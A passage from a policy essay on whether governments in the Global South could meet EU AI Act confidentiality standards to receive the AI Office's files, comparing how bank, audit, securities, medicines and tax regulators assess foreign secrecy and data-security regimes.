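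Current rules also tend to judge each incident alone, which can hide harm that builds up across many small cases. Users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour at the peak of one episode. Any one image might not count as severe, but together they clearly did. A small country may see only a few such cases and miss the pattern. The AI Office could help by sharing counts of similar incidents, which would seldom reveal anything secret.

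The ten cases test the logic of the criteria but cannot show how often the criteria would fail in practice, because the researchers designed the criteria and chose the incidents themselves. The results also raise doubts about the flowchart. For example, the researchers discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, although they label it a near miss. Gomez and Machado add in their summary of the project, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, that triggers work only if it is clear who has which data at each stage.

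That is a problem of infrastructure as much as of criteria. In August 2026 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published a report on building systems to deal with AI incidents across borders. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, the report proposes six pillars for these systems and argues that existing ways of sharing information about cross-border risks are inadequate. Caio Machado worked on both the report and the escalation criteria, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

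### What AI authorities have exchanged

The AI Office's closest precedent is an administrative arrangement on the safety of general-purpose AI, which the Commission's digital department and Singapore's digital ministry signed in November 2024. It provides for exchanges of information and best practice, joint testing, and work on benchmarks and standards, all of which the two sides can do without opening a developer's confidential file. The arrangement shows that a foreign ministry can agree terms with the Commission without a treaty. But Singapore is one of the world's richest countries and has its own safety institute, so the arrangement is weak evidence of how the Commission would judge a ministry with a small security budget.

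The understanding with India is looser. At a meeting of the EU–India Trade and Technology Council in February 2025, the AI Office and the India AI Mission, a government programme, agreed to cooperate more closely. They planned to exchange information on open research questions about trustworthy AI and jointly develop tools for responsible AI. Thurnherr lists open research questions among the No Brainers, which suggests this exchange would require few assurances from either side.

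The international network has gone further by running joint tests. In the first exercise, presented in November 2024, researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could already download. Institutes later compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Kenya, the network's only founding member from Africa, took part in that exercise and in a third in 2025, on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

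These tests required participants to agree on methods and compare results, which Thurnherr would mostly place in the Gray Area. Kenya's participation is useful evidence that its experts can follow a shared protocol and produce comparable results. It is much weaker evidence that they can keep a developer's secrets, because the exercises focused on improving test methods and could use models that were already public. A future exercise could provide better evidence if the organisers gave participants unpublished test questions and checked after a year whether any had leaked. A leak would do little harm, and a participant that kept the questions secret could show that record to the AI Office.

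The most sensitive exchange that researchers cite was between two rich allies, Britain and the United States. Under an agreement signed in 2024, Britain's AI safety institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the results to its American counterpart, according to Pistillo and Stix.

| Exchange | Content | Thurnherr's tier |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office and Singapore, 2024 | Best practice, standards, plans for joint tests | Mostly No Brainers; test results in the Gray Area |
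| AI Office and India AI Mission, 2025 | Open research questions, tools for responsible AI | No Brainers |
| Joint tests by the network, including Kenya, 2024–25 | Methods and results | Mostly Gray Area |
| Britain and the United States, 2024 | Test results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High Trust if shared before release, otherwise Gray Area |

Governments may exchange more than they announce, so High Trust material could have gone to a country in the Global South without public notice. But the newer plans show no sign of a change. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, the declaration from the February 2026 summit refers to a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for technical resources and best practices. Best practices again fall into the No Brainers category.

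### What the Bridgetown summit agreed

On 23 November 2026, the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It produced no binding agreement on sharing information. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the hosts issued a political appeal with no firm financial commitments, and that it is unclear which governments officially support it. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, whose companies develop most of the leading models.

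UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked governments "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and to develop it within a year, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The framework would include independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also called for more openness about near misses so that countries can learn from one another. Such openness would address one of the gaps that Gomez and colleagues found in the AI Act.

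Before the Barbados summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the organisers wanted to make national approaches more compatible without imposing a single model. They never aimed for binding rules. Gill hoped for common terms, comparable evaluations and information about serious incidents. Much of this could start with No Brainers, since governments can agree on what to call an incident without disclosing any actual incidents.

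Neither Xinhua nor Berliner Zeitung reports any terms for protecting confidential information. Governments will need such terms if companies and regulators are to report serious incidents across borders in useful detail. They could negotiate them at three 2027 meetings that Gill listed: the UN's second global dialogue on AI governance in New York in May, a summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. For a country that wants access to the AI Office's files, a common definition of an incident and a standard confidentiality clause would be more useful than another general appeal.

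Funding is also uncertain. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build their AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but he named no donors in the appeal. A ministry that needs secure computers to receive confidential files cannot yet count on the fund to pay for them.

### Whether Southern governments need the files

Some would say that governments in the Global South get most of the benefit of European oversight without seeing anything confidential. If the AI Office makes a developer fix a dangerous weakness, the company will usually fix it in the model it sells everywhere. That makes a hospital in Kigali safer without Rwanda having to promise anything or spend money on security.

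This is a good reason to ask for less information. Few ministries could do much with a description of a model's architecture, and most should not spend scarce money on qualifying to hold one. The same point is a weaker argument against sharing incident reports, because safeguards can fail, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

A safeguard that works in Europe may not work elsewhere. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in Bridgetown that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung. A company might also sell a different version outside the EU, or a local firm might build the model into a product that EU regulators have not seen. To judge whether test results apply to its own country, a foreign regulator would need some information about how the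 developer tested the model.

Governments could also get information directly from developers by requiring it in purchase contracts. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have the right to switch off what they have bought, and a government could demand prompt notice of incidents in the same contract. This would not need the Commission's approval. But the contract would not cover models that private banks and hospitals buy, and a small country may have too little bargaining power to insist on these terms. The government would also have to rely on the company's account, with no regulator to check it. Still, a ministry that needs only basic warnings should probably try this first.

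### Secrecy tests as gatekeeping

A more political objection is that wealthy countries could use secrecy tests to decide who takes part in AI governance. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western governments and companies dominate AI rulemaking and often sideline the priorities of the rest of the world. They note that frameworks such as the EU AI Act are gaining influence without the participation of most of the countries they call the Global Majority.

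The EU and the African Union prioritize different AI risks. The EU's Code of Practice specifies four: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, covers environmental damage, system-level problems such as bias, structural harms such as unemployment, and threats to African values, including the loss of native knowledge. An African regulator could spend years meeting Europe's secrecy standards and then receive files that contain little about its main concerns. The Commission might also decide that a request for information about one of those concerns was not "necessary" under Article 78(5).

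Because the AI Act does not define "adequate", an applicant cannot tell a security concern from a political one. Defenders of secrecy tests can answer that a stolen file does the same damage whatever the recipient thinks about AI and unemployment. Without some test, developers would object to every transfer and the AI Office would probably share nothing. This defense is persuasive, but it assumes that the test is only about secrecy.

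The Commission could meet much of this objection by publishing its criteria, applying them equally to rich and poor countries, and giving reasons when it refuses. It could also base its security requirements on the information requested, as Pistillo and Stix suggest for safety institutes, so that a country asking for an anonymised incident report would not need the same level of security as one asking for a model report.

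Southern governments had little part in writing the definitions of risk, and better secrecy rules would not change that. Governments in Africa and Latin America can press for broader definitions now, in the talks that follow Bridgetown, while they build the secure systems they would need for confidential files. They do not have to pass a confidentiality review first, because Thurnherr counts incident definitions and risk management standards among the "No Brainers."

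### Assurances for what Southern governments supply

Some of the most useful information would go from the Global South to Europe or the United States, though most proposals for sharing assume that secrets will travel in the opposite direction. A Kenyan regulator might hold reports of harm that no European hospital has seen. It might also have test questions in Kiswahili, or know of a weakness in a government system that uses a foreign model.

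A leak in Brussels could also hurt people in Nairobi. An attacker could exploit the weakness before the ministry fixed it, and the test questions would lose their value. A patient could find that a European official had passed on their medical details without permission. The developer might also learn that Kenya was investigating it.

Article 78 requires the AI Office to keep such information confidential, but its rule on consulting whoever supplied it does not mention authorities outside the EU. The EU's law on access to documents could still force a release. A foreign ministry therefore has good reason to ask for the same promises it gives, including that the AI Office will not pass on information without the ministry's written consent and will warn it promptly of any leak.

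Asking for these terms may improve a country's chances. On the narrow reading of "necessary" in Article 78(5), a ministry that can supply evidence of local incidents has a better claim than one that only wants to receive files. The AI Office's own record of incidents has gaps, so it could benefit from that evidence. A ministry could start by sending one well-documented, anonymised report under mutual terms, which would also show it how the AI Office treats information from abroad.

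## How financial, audit and medicines regulators have judged foreign secrecy rules

There is no published test of adequate confidentiality for governments that want the AI Office's files. But EU bodies have for years compared the secrecy rules that bind foreign bank supervisors and audit regulators with Europe's own, and published the results. Authorities in countries including Argentina and Thailand have passed these reviews. The reviewers work mainly from statutes and staff rules, so their findings are a better guide to what a country's law should contain than to how well its officials keep secrets.

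### How the European Banking Authority compares secrecy laws

The supervisors of a large international bank exchange information about it in a standing group called a college. A supervisor from outside the EU can take part only if its confidentiality rules are equivalent to the EU's "in the opinion of all competent authorities", so one European supervisor with doubts could keep out a foreign supervisor the others trust. To make that less likely, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates bank supervision, compares foreign confidentiality rules with the EU's once on behalf of all the European supervisors.

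The European Banking Authority (EBA) published its first assessments of foreign secrecy rules in 2015. The EBA's *Guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality and professional secrecy regimes* (2022) extended the method from supervisory colleges to cooperation arrangements, and from ordinary bank supervision to payment services, money laundering and the handling of failing banks. European supervisors can depart from the EBA's view, but they must give reasons, and the EBA treats a failure to respond as non-compliance.

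The European Banking Authority (EBA) assesses a foreign secrecy regime against four principles and also checks its penalties. It lists the articles of foreign law that satisfy each requirement.

The first principle is that the law must recognise confidential information as a category. The Capital Requirements Directive, the main EU law behind the test, includes in this category all information that supervisors receive in the course of their duties. Outside criminal cases, they may disclose it only in a summary that identifies no individual bank. A foreign document is therefore protected from the moment it arrives. A law that covered only customers' account details would leave most of a supervisor's files unprotected. A digital ministry could have the same problem if its law protected only classified papers and personal data.

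Under the directive, the duty of secrecy must also cover everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, as well as auditors and experts acting on its behalf. Regulators meet this requirement in different ways. China's bank regulator has separate rules for seconded and contract staff, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has a policy on the jobs employees take after they leave, and the regulator of Abu Dhabi's financial centre writes the duty into employment contracts. An AI ministry would need similar rules, because it would probably have to borrow university researchers to interpret a model evaluation.

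EU law then lets supervisors use the information only to check that banks follow the rules, to impose penalties and to defend their decisions in court, so they may not use it to help a domestic bank win business. A ministry that received a developer's six-month plans would need an equally firm rule against passing them to a national AI company.

The EBA's entries often give the most space to onward disclosure, because so many bodies can ask for a supervisor's files. The directive allows supervisors to inform central banks, deposit insurers and certain others on set conditions, but they generally need the express consent of another country's supervisor to pass on information it gave them. Argentina's entry cites its civil procedure code and the exemptions in its access-to-information law, and South Korea's cites the law on its parliament. The reviewers evidently wanted to know who could force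 a supervisor to hand over documents, as well as whom it could choose to tell.

The entries on sanctions usually list both criminal and disciplinary penalties. In Brazil, a central bank official who leaks confidential information can face prosecution under the bank secrecy law and dismissal under the law on public servants.

Peru's entry, which the EBA published in December 2025, shows what a Southern authority relied on:

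| Element | What EU law expects | What Peru's entry cites |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | A category covering what supervisors learn in their work | Banking law, central bank law, transparency law |
| Professional secrecy | A duty on current and former staff and outside experts | Banking law, internal rules on information exchanged with foreign regulators |
| Permitted use | Supervisory tasks only | Banking law, transparency law |
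| Onward disclosure | Specified recipients, on set conditions | Constitution, banking law, transparency law, administrative procedure law, intelligence law, internal rules |
| Sanctions | Penalties for breaches | Criminal code, law on officials and contractors, internal rules |

Most of these are general laws that Peru would need anyway. The exception is the internal rules, which the supervisor wrote specifically to protect information it exchanges with foreign regulators and international organisations. Japan's central bank and South Korea's financial supervisor have similar rules. A ministry can often issue such rules without waiting for parliament, but they cannot override a statute that requires disclosure. Peru's entry therefore also has to address its transparency law and Article 97 of its constitution, on investigations by Congress.

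A ministry could fill in the same table for itself before approaching the AI Office. If it had nothing to enter under onward disclosure, for instance, it would know which law to change first.

### Which Southern supervisors passed

The EBA's 2022 list includes the central banks of Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Uruguay, Mexico's banking and securities commission, and the bank regulators of China, Turkey and Abu Dhabi's financial centre. EBA (2025) added Peru's banking, insurance and pensions supervisor and confirmed that the successor to China's bank regulator also qualifies. Neither document includes an African or Indian authority.

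The EBA publishes only positive results, so the absence of African and Indian supervisors does not show that they failed. It began the reviews so that foreign supervisors could join supervisory colleges, which gave it most reason to review countries where European banks do a lot of business. Spanish banks own large subsidiaries in Latin America, which probably explains why the region has so many positive results. An AI ministry in a country that matters little to European companies could have good laws and still wait a long time for the EU to assess them.

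The EBA gives every listed authority the same one-word verdict, "Equivalent", so an applicant cannot see how close any of them came to failing. The verdict covers only the areas the EBA assessed, which were banking, payments, money laundering and failing banks for Peru's supervisor, but only banking for Brazil's and Mexico's. European supervisors still decide whether they need an arrangement with a foreign authority or want it in a supervisory college, so the verdict does not entitle an authority to any files.

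### Audit files and the need to send something back

Audit regulation is a closer legal comparison with the AI Act, because the Commission itself makes the decision and uses the word "adequate". An auditor's working papers, the notes and evidence behind an opinion on a company's accounts, are also sensitive because they can contain trade secrets and personal data. A national audit regulator in the EU may allow their transfer to a foreign regulator only if the Commission has declared that regulator's requirements adequate.

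The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/1010* (2016) gave that approval to the regulators of Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Thailand, and to six others, including those of South Korea and Dubai's financial centre. The Commission considered each regulator's powers, its safeguards against breaches of secrecy, and whether its country's law allowed it to cooperate with EU authorities. The benchmark was the EU's own rules on cooperation between audit regulators "or essentially equivalent functional results", so a foreign law could take a different form if it achieved the same results.

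This reading of "adequate" is demanding but practical. It does not bind the Commission when it applies the AI Act, but it is probably a better guide than the case law on personal data because it concerns one regulator's ability to protect another's commercially sensitive files.

The Commission found that all 11 regulators had adequate safeguards that prohibited and punished disclosure by current or former employees. Its doubts about Indonesia and South Africa concerned whether their regulators could send documents to Europe. Indonesia's regulator had that power only under some interpretations of the law. South Africa's regulator needed the auditor's consent to share inspection reports and documents it had obtained in inspections. The Commission approved both regulators only until 31 July 2019 and promised to monitor them closely.

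An AI ministry could have the same problem. It might draft good rules to protect the information it receives, then find that its own law forbids it to send the AI Office a local incident report, or requires the developer's permission first. That would weaken its case under the narrow reading of "necessary" in Article 78(5).

### Approval without a working arrangement

Even after an adequacy decision, the foreign regulator still needs a reciprocal working arrangement with the regulator of each EU country whose files it wants, and any transfer of personal data must meet the usual conditions. The arrangement lets the foreign regulator use the files only to oversee auditors, and it protects professional secrets and sensitive commercial information, including intellectual property. The auditor may deal with the foreign regulator on these matters only through the European regulator. Member states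 must send their arrangements to the Commission, which can reassess a country at any time and withdraw its approval.

South Africa's case shows that the first step can achieve little alone. Its regulator had not signed an arrangement with any EU country by the time its approval ran out in 2019. The European Commission (2020) approved it again the following April, after European audit regulators had re-examined South Africa's law, which had not changed. The new approval was temporary, running from 1 May 2020 to 30 April 2026, because nobody had worked with the South African regulator enough to know whether the consent rule was a real obstacle.

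The country could not gain permanent approval without a record of cooperation, and it had no record because no one had yet cooperated with it. According to the Commission, some EU countries had shown interest. A sensible way for an AI ministry to avoid this problem is to exchange low-risk material early, so that partners have some evidence to examine when it asks for more.

The 2020 decision also deals with a gap in South Africa's secrecy rules. The law could require the audit regulator to share information with another "appropriate regulator" at home, though it left the audit regulator some discretion. The Commission did not treat this as a reason to refuse. It suggested that EU countries' working arrangements require the South African regulator to ask for consent before sharing information and list the bodies that could receive it. Such arrangements can evidently make up for some weakness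 in national law, but only where the law leaves officials a choice.

The Commission hopes that audit regulators will eventually rely on each other's oversight, so that transfers of working papers become the exception. Southern AI authorities might want a similar arrangement, since a ministry that trusted the AI Office's assessment of a model could often use the conclusions without receiving the underlying file.

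Each approval also covers only a particular authority or area of law, whatever the country's general reputation. Brazil has done better than most countries. The EBA approved its central bank, and the Commission approved its securities commission for audit files. In January 2026 the Commission also adopted an adequacy decision on Brazil's protection of personal data, according to the law firm Kennedys' guide *EU - Brazil adequacy decisions*. That decision could make it easier to send Brazil an incident report that names a patient, if the transfer falls within its scope. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asked the Commission to keep monitoring onward transfers and access by public authorities. The AI Office could not use any of the three decisions to establish whether a new Brazilian AI regulator could keep a developer's trade secrets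 confidential.

### One review for many securities regulators

Negotiating with regulators one at a time is slow, especially for a small country. Securities regulators have avoided much of this work through their global association, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Since 2002, its members have been able to sign a single multilateral memorandum on exchanging information for investigations, and more than 120 have done so.

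An applicant must cite its own law to show that it can obtain the kinds of information others may request, send that information abroad, and keep what it receives confidential. Officials from regulators that have already signed check the answers. If the applicant lacks a necessary power, it has to get the law changed before it can sign as a full participant. The prospect of membership gives a regulator an argument for changing the law that it can take to its own parliament, which a vague promise of better relations with Brussels would not.

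The memorandum also requires a regulator that receives a court order or other binding demand for shared information to warn the regulator that supplied the information before complying, and to claim any exemption the law allows. This gives the supplier a chance to object, though it does not guarantee secrecy. An AI ministry could copy the rule almost word for word.

Article 78(5) allows multilateral arrangements, so a group of AI authorities could set up a similar review. But the securities regulators' system depends on most members having something to offer. A market manipulator may hold accounts in a dozen countries, and any of their regulators may need help from the others. Very few authorities hold the most sensitive information about advanced AI models, and they would have less to gain from opening membership to everyone.

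### India's refusal of foreign inspectors

European authorities sometimes want to see more than documents, and a government may then object on grounds of sovereignty. The longest recent such dispute concerned clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee that a trade goes through. European banks in Mumbai use the Clearing Corporation of India for trades in government bonds, currencies and interest-rate derivatives. They can be clearing members there on normal terms only if the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, recognises the corporation.

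The dispute began in October 2022, when ESMA sought the right to audit and inspect the clearing corporation directly. The Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the corporation, called the demand "extra-jurisdictional" (Saha, 2026, *RBI-ESMA agreement allows CCIL to reapply for latter's recognition*). That month ESMA announced that it would stop recognising six Indian clearing houses, saying that it had no cooperation arrangements with their regulators (The Indian Express, *RBI, EU markets regulator ESMA sign MoU for information sharing*). It withdrew recognition in April 2023, which raised the capital that European banks had to hold against trades cleared in India (Business Standard, *CCIL secures ESMA recognition, ending three-year regulatory impasse*).

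The two regulators announced a memorandum on 27 January 2026, the day that India and the EU concluded their trade talks. It allows ESMA to "place reliance on" the Indian central bank's own supervision (Reserve Bank of India (2026)). ESMA's recognition of the clearing corporation took effect on 30 June. It was based on the memorandum, effective supervision by the central bank and an earlier Commission decision that India's rules were equivalent (ESMA (2026)). In September, ESMA signed a similar memorandum with India's securities regulator. Lai (2026) reported that by November, European banks in India were cutting their contingency costs.

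In Business Standard's *RBI-Esma pact likely to need reboot if India's concerns not resolved*, unnamed sources say India expects the EU to deal with its objections in the next revision of the clearing rules. If the EU does not, the memorandum may need renegotiating.

In this dispute, Europe wanted to inspect an Indian institution, whereas an AI ministry would be asking Europe for information. Secrecy was also not the main issue. But the same objection could arise if the AI Office insisted on inspecting a ministry's secure rooms before sending it a model report, as the EU does before it exchanges classified information. The Indian settlement suggests a compromise in which a national body that both sides trust, such as an independent audit office, inspects the ministry and reports its findings to the AI Office.

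An AI ministry would have less leverage than the Reserve Bank of India had. The deadlock with the Reserve Bank cost European companies money, because BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Société Générale all had business at stake, yet it lasted more than three years. If the AI Office turned down a ministry in Dhaka, no European company would lose anything, and the developers concerned might prefer that outcome. The ministry would therefore do well to offer an inspection before anyone demanded one, perhaps in return for a similar inspection of how the AI Office protects information from abroad.

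### What medicines regulators exchange

Medicines are more like AI than bank accounts or audits are, because the same product can harm people in many countries at once. The European Medicines Agency exchanges unpublished information with some foreign regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration, under confidentiality arrangements. A medicines file can contain manufacturing secrets, patients' data and early reports of side effects, much as a developer's file with the AI Office can combine technical secrets with reports of harm.

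The early reports are the most useful part of the comparison. To warn doctors that a medicine appears to damage the liver, a foreign regulator needs to know which product is involved, what happened to patients and how strong the evidence is, but not how the company makes the drug.

But medicines regulators often start from a stronger position. Brazil's ANVISA decides whether a medicine can be sold in the country, so it can require the manufacturer to give it detailed evidence directly. When it talks to a foreign counterpart, both may already have examined the product. Few Southern governments can require the same of an AI developer. They would be asking the AI Office for information they cannot get any other way, and the developer could reasonably say that it never agreed to let them see it.

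### What a review of documents misses

A legal review is best at identifying whether a foreign authority could be compelled to disclose a file. Reviewers can read a freedom-of-information law and see whether it exempts material received in confidence. They can also check whether the law prohibits misuse, but not whether officials obey it. A legal review reveals little about the risk of theft or accidental leaks.

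The EBA's list has columns for legal definitions, duties, uses, disclosures and penalties, but none for computer security. Some entries cite internal rules, such as the information security policy of Japan's Financial Services Agency and its rule on grading and handling information. But the list records only that these rules are part of the agency's regime. It does not show whether staff follow them, who can open a shared folder, or how soon the agency would notice that someone had copied it.

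The published results also do not show how often any of these countries has punished a leak. A criminal penalty that prosecutors never use is a weak deterrent, but the written law looks the same whether or not they use it. An applicant could fill this gap with figures on investigations and disciplinary cases. If there were no cases at all, the figures would be ambiguous, because either no leaks occurred or the authorities did not look for them.

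Laws also change after regulators review them. In its 2025 update, the EBA noted that Serbia had replaced three of the banking-law articles its earlier assessment relied on. It concluded that the new provisions were equivalent too, but a different amendment could have weakened confidentiality protections before anyone noticed. A confidentiality arrangement for AI should require each side to report relevant changes in its law when they happen.

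Despite these weaknesses, a review of documents is a reasonable place to start. It costs the applicant little, does not require foreign inspectors to enter a government building, and identifies legal faults that encryption cannot fix. Legal assurances might be enough for an anonymised incident warning, but for a description of the weaknesses in a model's safeguards, the AI Office would also want evidence of how the ministry protects its systems. Tax authorities already seek such evidence before they exchange data.

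### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bank supervisors share confidential information largely because each sees only part of the same bank. When a bank based in Madrid has a subsidiary in Lima, Spanish supervisors need information about the subsidiary and Peruvian supervisors need information about the parent. Audit regulators have a similar relationship when a company in one country has issued securities in another. Both sides therefore have reason to sign an information-sharing agreement and keep to it, since either can stop cooperating. A ministry in a country with no AI developer has less leverage, because it has little to withhold beyond its evidence of how models behave locally.

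The authorities that passed were also mostly well-established regulators. Brazil's entry relies on a financial system law from 1964 and a bank secrecy law from 2001, so its central bank has had decades to train staff and settle disputes about what they may disclose. Many AI authorities are new, and some are small teams inside ministries whose main job is to promote the technology. A new authority could adopt Brazil's wording within months, but training staff and settling such disputes would take longer.

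A leak of AI safety information could also do more lasting damage than a leak from a bank supervisor. If a supervisor discloses that a bank is short of money, depositors may panic and the bank may fail, but the information goes out of date and governments have ways to contain the crisis. A method for getting dangerous biological advice out of a model could remain useful to criminals for as long as people could run that model or a similar one. Punishing the official responsible would not make the method secret again. The AI Office would therefore have good reason to set a higher standard for such material than the EBA sets for supervisory files, and to keep some of it in Brussels however strong the applicant's secrecy laws were.

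In a few countries, the existing approvals could still shorten the process. Suppose a flaw in an AI customer-service agent threatened banks in Lima. Peru's banking supervisor already has secrecy rules that the EBA considers equivalent to Europe's, and it probably counts as a regulatory authority under the AI Act. The AI Office would still need a confidentiality arrangement with the supervisor, and would have to check that the secrecy rules covered information about AI models as well as banks. But European officials have already examined the supervisor's legal duties, which they have not done for most AI ministries.

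## How tax authorities test a country before sending it data

Before tax authorities send bank-account data to another country, they have experts examine its laws, offices, computer systems and staff checks. This goes further than the published reviews of bank and audit regulators, which rest mainly on statutes and staff rules. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes runs the tax reviews. It has 172 members and is based at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Many Southern governments have passed, some only after years of help.

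### What a country gets for passing

Countries exchange the data under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Forum's members adopted in 2014. Banks identify customers who are tax residents of other countries and report their accounts to the local tax authority. Once a year, that authority sends the details to the customers' home countries. If a Kenyan businessman keeps money in Zurich, Kenya's tax authority can learn of the account without suspecting him of anything. If the data leaked, criminals would learn how much he has and where he keeps it.

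Governments that commit to the standard agree to exchange data with every jurisdiction that wants it and meets the confidentiality requirements, according to the OECD's *Unleashing the potential of automatic exchange of information for developing countries* (2021). A country that thinks a partner is stalling can trigger a peer review of the delay. A finance minister can therefore say roughly what the government will get in return for spending on security. Article 78(5) of the AI Act only permits sharing, so a country that spends on security has no similar assurance of receiving information.

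### A review from start to finish

The tax authority first completes a questionnaire. It must describe how foreign data would move through the organisation, from arrival to destruction, so that reviewers know which offices and systems to examine. They judge the answers against the OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment*, which contain nine requirements: one on the law, six on information security and two on breaches.

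The legal requirement is close to what the European Banking Authority looks for. National law must protect taxpayer information, including anything received under a treaty. Officials may read, use or disclose it only in the specific, limited circumstances that the exchange agreement allows. A freedom-of-information law with no exemption for foreign data would presumably fail this requirement.

The six security requirements cover much that a review of statutes would miss:

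| Area | What the tax authority must have |
|---|---|
| Management | A written security policy owned by senior managers, regular risk management, plans for keeping services running |
| Staff | Background checks on applicants, employees and contractors; regular training; procedures for people who leave or change jobs |
| Premises | Secure perimeters and entry controls for employees, visitors and contractors |
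| Computer systems | Protection for devices, servers and software; access only for people who need it, at the lowest level their work requires |
| Documents | Rules for naming, classifying, sharing, storing and destroying information |
| Operations | Logs and alerts that can detect unauthorised access, handling of vulnerabilities and incidents, security audits |

Access logs give some protection against misuse by insiders, which is otherwise hard to detect. They can show that an official opened a file without a reason to, but not what the official then did with the contents. The authority must also make sure its staff know which information came from abroad. An AI ministry would need to do the same, since an official could easily paste a sentence about a model's weaknesses into a domestic briefing paper, where nobody would know that a foreign partner had supplied it in confidence.

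The benchmark for all six is the ISO/IEC 27000 series of international information security standards. Organisations can obtain a certificate for meeting ISO/IEC 27001, while ISO/IEC 27002 lists nearly 100 common controls, according to ISO27001security's *Information security policies*. The Global Forum does not ask for a certificate, and it also accepts equivalent standards or a country's own framework if it is just as good.

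A certificate would still be useful evidence for an AI ministry to offer. But an organisation chooses which of its operations to certify, so the certificate might not cover the office that would receive the AI Office's files. It also would not show that national law exempts foreign information from disclosure. The ministry would have to state what the certificate covered and address disclosure law separately.

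The last two requirements concern breaches. The law must allow significant penalties for improper access, disclosure or use. The tax authority needs procedures for investigating suspected breaches, punishing the people responsible and preventing a repeat, and it must tell its foreign partners what happened and how it responded. The reviewers also consider whether the authority applies its penalties effectively, which the European Banking Authority's published lists do not show.

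The reviewers are information security experts from other members' tax administrations, supported by the Forum's permanent staff. They recommend fixes for any problems they find. Every country is assessed once before its first exchange and again afterwards. The Forum has now added a third round because technology and cyber threats change so quickly, according to the OECD. Using peers probably makes the reviews strict and practical, because the experts' own governments will send data to the country under review and have to pass the same test.

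*The methodologies for the Global Forum's AEOI peer reviews* (OECD, 2023) explains that the Forum publishes its findings on countries' tax reporting laws but keeps the results of confidentiality assessments secret. The secrecy makes sense because a list of weaknesses in a tax authority's security would be useful to a thief, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether reviewers treat rich and poor countries alike.

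### Sending data without receiving any

A country that fails the review can still take part by sending data to others and receiving none, which the Forum calls non-reciprocal exchange. At the end of 2022, 35 developing countries and territories were taking part, and 10 of them, all financial centres, only sent data, according to the OECD's *Update on the Implementation of the 2021 Strategy on Unleashing the Potential* (2023). Some jurisdictions choose this status because they have no direct taxes and so no use for the data, while others have it provisionally until they fix their security.

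This arrangement is a poor deal in the short run for a country in the second group, because its banks and officials do the work while other governments collect the tax. But an AI ministry could benefit from a similar arrangement by sending the AI Office anonymised incident reports while improving its own systems. It should ask at the start what it would have to do before the AI Office shared information in return. Otherwise the AI Office would have little reason to start sharing.

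Countries that pass can lose their access later. If reviewers find serious problems, the Forum can suspend a country's clearance to receive data until the reviewers judge the problems fixed. Individual partners can also suspend automatic exchange with a country that does not comply, under Section 7 of the model agreement between tax authorities. The Forum also has a procedure for responding to breaches, such as the 2019 theft of taxpayers' records from Bulgaria's revenue agency.

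The threat of suspension works well in tax because new data is due every year, and a government that relies on it would lose a lot if it stopped. The threat would work almost as well on a ministry that received regular incident warnings from the AI Office. It would be much weaker protection for a single report on how to get around a model's safeguards, because the ministry might never need another.

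### How many countries have passed, and with what help

By March 2026, 54 of the 129 jurisdictions committed to automatic exchange were developing countries, and 41 of the 54 had started, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity-building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026). Some of the 41 may only send data. In its 2023 update, the OECD counted 27 developing countries cleared to receive data, of which 10 had passed without technical assistance and 17 after getting some.

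In 2024, developing countries received details of 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion and sent details of 21 million accounts worth €440 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026).

The Forum begins its help by asking the finance minister, or another official senior enough to commit the government, to sign a letter promising to work towards exchange. Its staff then assess how mature the tax authority's security is, draw up a work plan and help the government choose a realistic date for its first exchange. The OECD expects the process to take three to four years in countries that seem ready, and five to six in others that could gain a lot but need more time. If a country falls too far behind its plan, the Forum can suspend its support.

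Security takes the most work because laws and transmission systems are much the same everywhere, but each tax authority has its own buildings, computers and habits, and some depend on IT services shared across the whole government. The Forum relied on outside consultants until 2019, when it hired its first in-house security adviser. It has since published a confidentiality toolkit, and it offers members templates for a security policy, remote access rules and an information security officer's job description. In 2025 it gave intensive support of all kinds to 88 developing countries. It does not pay for equipment or software, but it will discuss possible funding sources with governments.

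The most useful idea in this programme for a poor country is probably the secure perimeter, a heavily protected physical or virtual area inside the tax authority. A few officials can receive and work on foreign data there while the rest of the organisation slowly brings its security up to standard. The Forum wrote guidance on it in 2023 for countries with limited resources. The approach would suit an AI ministry even better, since there would be few AI Office files and only a handful of people would need to read them.

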